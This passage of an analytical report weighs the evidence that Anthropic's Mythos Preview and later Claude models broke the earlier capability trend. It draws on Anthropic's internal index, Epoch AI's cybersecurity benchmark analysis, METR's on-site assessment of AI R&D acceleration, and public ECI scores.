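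The distance above the old line is a steadier way to describe one model. The 5.8 points in the example are Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview, published in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the same line. The line rises 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of trend and Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead.

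Anthropic's slope calculation leaves out Opus 4.7 because it set no record. In April, a plot of only record-setting models would have shown a line turning upwards, while a plot of every release would have shown one high point followed by a model back near the line. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, lists several explanations that fit the second plot. The jump may be a fluke, since one data point should barely move a trend. Anthropic had been lagging on the ECI and may have just caught up. Or the company may have used an unusually large amount of computing power for Mythos, which would bring later progress forward without making it faster. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, so it was probably much larger than its predecessors. Opus 4.7 was probably smaller, which makes it a poor test of whether the jump lasted.

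Anthropic tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break from the trend at release. A bend remained, but its size varied a lot with the data and the method. The company also refitted the index 100 times on random samples of 80% of the benchmarks. Mythos Preview had wide error bars because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, and resampling can't resolve this because every sample comes from the set the company already tracks.

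### The cybersecurity scores

Anthropic also made a narrower claim, that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Sceptics concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. Two months after the announcement, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found two flaws in the sceptics' comparison.

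Testers got some of the scores by running an early checkpoint, a copy of the model that Anthropic saved before training was complete. That checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, but the version that partners received in April was much stronger. As with Llama 4 Maverick, two models shared one name, but here the confusion hid a jump.

Scores on many of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum. Mythos Preview solved nearly every task a model could solve on Cybench and CyberGym, two of the older tests, so these tests could not show how far ahead of GPT-5.5 it was. The gap became visible after other groups published harder benchmarks and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the April version.

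Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into an index using the same statistical method as the ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both intervals exclude zero, but they overlap, so the evidence that Mythos Preview was above the trend is stronger than the evidence that it was far above GPT-5.5.

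This is a much better check on Anthropic's claim than the AECI, but the fifteen benchmarks are not fifteen independent witnesses. Epoch attributes much of the jump to four of them:

- Anthropic built SCONE-Bench and supplied the Mythos Preview score, so it adds little to a check on Anthropic.
- ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which outside groups built, both use known flaws in real software, and some of those flaws are in the same browser component. A newer model may have read more about them during training.
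- AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks that an AI agent has to work through from start to finish, so memorised facts about particular flaws should help less.

Another weakness of ExploitBench and ExploitGym is that their builders had good reason to choose tasks that current models found hard, since models had already outgrown the older tests. As with the 2024 benchmarks, such selection can make the next model's gain look larger than it is. Epoch also had to estimate what share of ExploitGym tasks are solvable. It assumed 65%, and its results hardly change for any figure of 50% or more.

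AISI's ranges are therefore the most useful of the four. On one of them, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the exercise in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten. A rival with the same 30% success rate would fail all ten only about 3% of the time. Three successes are a small sample, though. If Mythos Preview's true rate were 10%, an equally good rival would fail all ten about 35% of the time. Epoch's index includes AISI's other range, The Last Ones, but omits Cooling Tower because AISI did not publish Mythos Preview's average progress on it.

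Another outside test, CyScenarioBench from the security company Irregular, gives some idea of whether the jump lasted. According to Anthropic's launch post for Claude Mythos 5, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs, Claude Opus 4.8, a later model from the cheaper Opus line, completed 16.6%, and Mythos 5, released in June, completed 36.7%. These results suggest that the gain was specific to the Mythos line and that Opus models had not yet caught up, which fits the explanation that Mythos was a larger model.

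### Finding weaknesses compared with exploiting them

The evidence on vulnerability discovery is much weaker, mainly because no public benchmark of it still had room for scores to rise. Epoch therefore looked at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 notable organisations reported. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The spike began when Mythos Preview arrived.

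Counts like these depend on effort as well as ability. Anthropic's partner programme included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so many more searches were under way. An older model with the same budget might also have produced a spike. Some of the partners' praise wasn't specific to Mythos. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported doing a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but it was writing about frontier models in general, including OpenAI's.

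Some evidence suggests that older models could have found some of these flaws. AISLE, a start-up, claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large body of code. The maintainers of curl, widely used networking software, had already run several AI scanners on their code. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

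Epoch takes the curl result as a sign that earlier AIs were already very good at discovery. But previous searches may have left only one flaw to find. In that case even a much better model would have found only one, and the result would be little help in comparing the models. A fair test would give the old and new models the same budget on the same code, with a known number of flaws still in it. Until somebody does that, outside support for the claim of a leap is good for exploitation but weak for discovery. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in discovery lies mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter.

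### Whether the jump was general

The AECI is meant to measure general capability, so a jump in cybersecurity alone would not confirm the jump on the AECI. The two outside measures that come closest to measuring general capability are METR's time horizon and the public ECI.

METR tested the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at "at least 16 hours". Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. If horizons double every four months, a model released two months later and exactly on trend would have a horizon of about 17 hours, and one released at the same time but five months ahead of trend would have about 40. METR's result is compatible with both, because its test suite gives no reliable readings above 16 hours. So the time horizon neither confirms the jump nor counts against it, although a chart with "at least 16 hours" at the top looks like confirmation.

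Critics placed Mythos Preview near the existing trend on the public ECI. One of them had an AI model convert Mythos Preview's AECI score to the public scale, using other models as reference points. That estimate deserves little weight, both because an AI model did the conversion and because at least one of the reference scores apparently doesn't match Epoch's published figure. Later models don't settle whether Mythos Preview was above the trend. If it was five months ahead in April, the trend would catch up in September, so a record-setting model released that month would be on the old trend line either way.

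The evidence for a general jump therefore comes from Anthropic's own index. The jump is probably real to some degree, since a model that much better at exploiting software is unlikely to be only average at everything else, and hard coding tasks probably draw on many of the same skills. But the only outside evidence for its size is in cybersecurity.

### A steeper line since October 2025

METR's assessment deals with a different kind of break. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, until 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

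According to findings quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR equates this to about two years of past progress in one year. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

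One lasting jump by Mythos Preview could not explain the figure of 1.9. The old pace was 13.6 points a year, so a year of growth at 1.9 times that pace would put Anthropic about 12 points above the old line, and Mythos Preview was only about 6 points above it. If the index's scale has stayed roughly the same since April, other models must account for about half of the gap. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, that finished training between July and October. Anthropic published the bend in April, before it trained these models, so they are a fair test of whether the bend would last. If Mythos Preview had been a fluke, later models should have drifted back towards the old line.

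The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it covers only one way of doing the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR tried other reasonable choices, and an estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no bend. The date of the bend was also chosen after Anthropic's April analysis had pointed to late 2025, and choosing a date that way tends to exaggerate the change.

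METR's result also doesn't count as a replication under this report's test, because METR analysed scores that Anthropic's software produced on Anthropic's benchmarks. METR is independent of Anthropic, and its access makes some explanations much less likely, such as invented scores or a convenient choice of models for the chart. But if Anthropic's benchmarks favour newer Claude models, METR's analysis has the same fault as Anthropic's.

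METR was also confident that a faster increase in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it found interviews and staff surveys consistent with AI use doubling the pace of progress. Users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but these informal polls measure how fast people feel they work, not model capability. In April, when staff reported a fourfold gain, Anthropic estimated that the gain would have to be about ten times larger to double the pace of progress. By that estimate, a twelvefold gain is not enough. Either the estimate was too high, or other things were also speeding up the work.

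### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions targeted information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

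ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the causes but a less convincing one for withholding the scores. Outsiders could refit the trend from a list of AECI values by date, and the list would not show a rival how to train a model. Anthropic already publishes some of these values in its system cards.

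METR gives reasons why its estimate might be too high or too low. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and might not extend to messier work. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's summary, METR may also be giving too little weight to causes other than AI, and to reasons why Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually low. On the other hand, METR may be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates have risen further recently and because the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than real-world impact.

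The concern about easily graded tasks is the most serious one for interpreting the 1.9, and Epoch AI had already raised it about the 2024 acceleration. Scores on an index of easily graded benchmarks could rise twice as fast while progress on other kinds of work continued at the same pace. That would still be a real change in the models, but a smaller one than a doubling of Anthropic's overall rate of improvement.

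### Why the public index did not bend

The public ECI shows no such change. The record rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about 16 points a year, and Epoch AI's fit to the period since September 2024 gives 14. At a steady 15 points a year, the record would have reached about 166 by September 2026. If the whole field had sped up 1.9 times in October 2025, it would have reached about 179. A 13-point gap would show on this index, so the field-wide pace of progress among released models very likely did not double. A field-wide speed-up of 1.3 times would have produced a record of about 170, too close to 166 to tell apart.

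Part of the disagreement comes from unreleased models, because METR's analysis includes Models 2, 3 and 4 and the public index cannot. thezvi writes that adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. If that is right, unreleased models explain only a small part of the difference.

Outsiders normally date a model by its release, but an unreleased model has only the date when its training ended, which may be months earlier than a release would have been. Suppose a company's models gain 20 points between a break in the trend and the end of its latest model's training a year later, and that model would be released two months after that. The rate of gain is 20 points a year if the model is dated by its training, and about 17 if it is dated by its release. An analyst who uses release dates for old models and training dates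 for new ones will find some acceleration even when there is none.

Including models from all developers made a bigger difference, lowering METR's estimate from 1.9 to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. METR suggests two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the company's own trend start too low and the 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the other companies' scores misleading and the 1.9 more reliable than the 1.4. The data don't show which explanation is right.

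A real speed-up at one company may not show on a chart of record scores. In an invented example, Company A has the best model in October 2025, with a score of 150, and gains 15 points a year. Company B is at 144, and that month it doubles its pace from 10 to 20 points a year. B needs about fourteen months to catch up, and until then A sets every record, so the chart keeps rising at a steady 15 points a year.

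Claude models may have pulled ahead of their earlier trend. In a LessWrong comment posted after METR's report (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*), nostalgebraist separates the public ECI by company. On this account, the 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their slope roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, at a different time, so the overall record never sped up twice. If Anthropic has now caught up and keeps its new pace, the public record should begin to rise faster too, and the next few record-setting models will show whether it does.

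Together, the two effects may be enough to reconcile the AECI with the public ECI. If dropping unreleased models lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.7, and lowers the 1.4 for all developers by the same proportion, the estimate for all released models is about 1.25. A speed-up that small would be hard to see on the public ECI. This calculation is rough because it combines numbers from different analyses.

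The remaining possible explanation for the disagreement is the benchmarks themselves. The AECI relies heavily on internal tests, and Anthropic may have trained its models on similar tasks, so the steeper line could partly reflect that training. If this were the main reason for the disagreement, the public ECI should show no bend even for Anthropic's models alone. nostalgebraist finds one there, without using the AECI or any unreleased model. This is the nearest thing so far to a convergent replication of METR's result, although the data are sparse and noisy, nostalgebraist already knew what METR had found, and some of the same public scores are used in both indices. thezvi is more cautious about the released models, and considered a single step at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace a defensible reading.

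### Outside measures that would count as replication

A measure that could replicate METR's finding has to cover Anthropic's models separately, use tasks that Anthropic did not choose, and still have room for scores to rise. These candidates would also help to separate the explanations:

| Outside measure | Anthropic sped up broadly | It sped up only on easily checked tasks | The AECI's internal benchmarks favour newer Claude models |
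|---|---|---|---|
| Public ECI, Claude models only | Bend in late 2025 | Bend in late 2025 | No bend |
| METR's own tasks, with enough long ones, Claude models only | Bend | Bend | No bend |
| Long, loosely defined projects that people grade | Bend | No bend | No bend |
| Public ECI, other companies' models only (control) | On trend | On trend | On trend |

The third row matters most for anyone who wants to know what the speed-up means in practice, and it is the hardest to fill. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's data on its own internal work already show slower progress on real tasks. At an 80% success rate, the length of real research task its models could handle grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. But Naam used little or no Anthropic data, because the company has not released such figures. His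 evidence makes the second column more plausible in general but does not test it for Claude.

No measure in the table can identify the cause. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have made the same gains from training models to reason at length that OpenAI made a year earlier. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Either cause should bend the trend upward on outside measures, but a late one-off gain should leave a steeper, straight line afterward, while AI that speeds up its own development could make the line keep bending.

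McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, which will be useful if it contains the scores but will not be an outside measure. On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports its own evaluations of public models. These are closer to the independent measure the test needs, because they don't depend on Anthropic's internal benchmarks or unreleased models. The main conclusion is that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Capabilities would also be improving rapidly on the old trend, so a replication has to show that the slope for Claude models changed around October 2025. If measurement is also getting harder, the next flat line on an outside test will be weaker evidence against a real speed-up.
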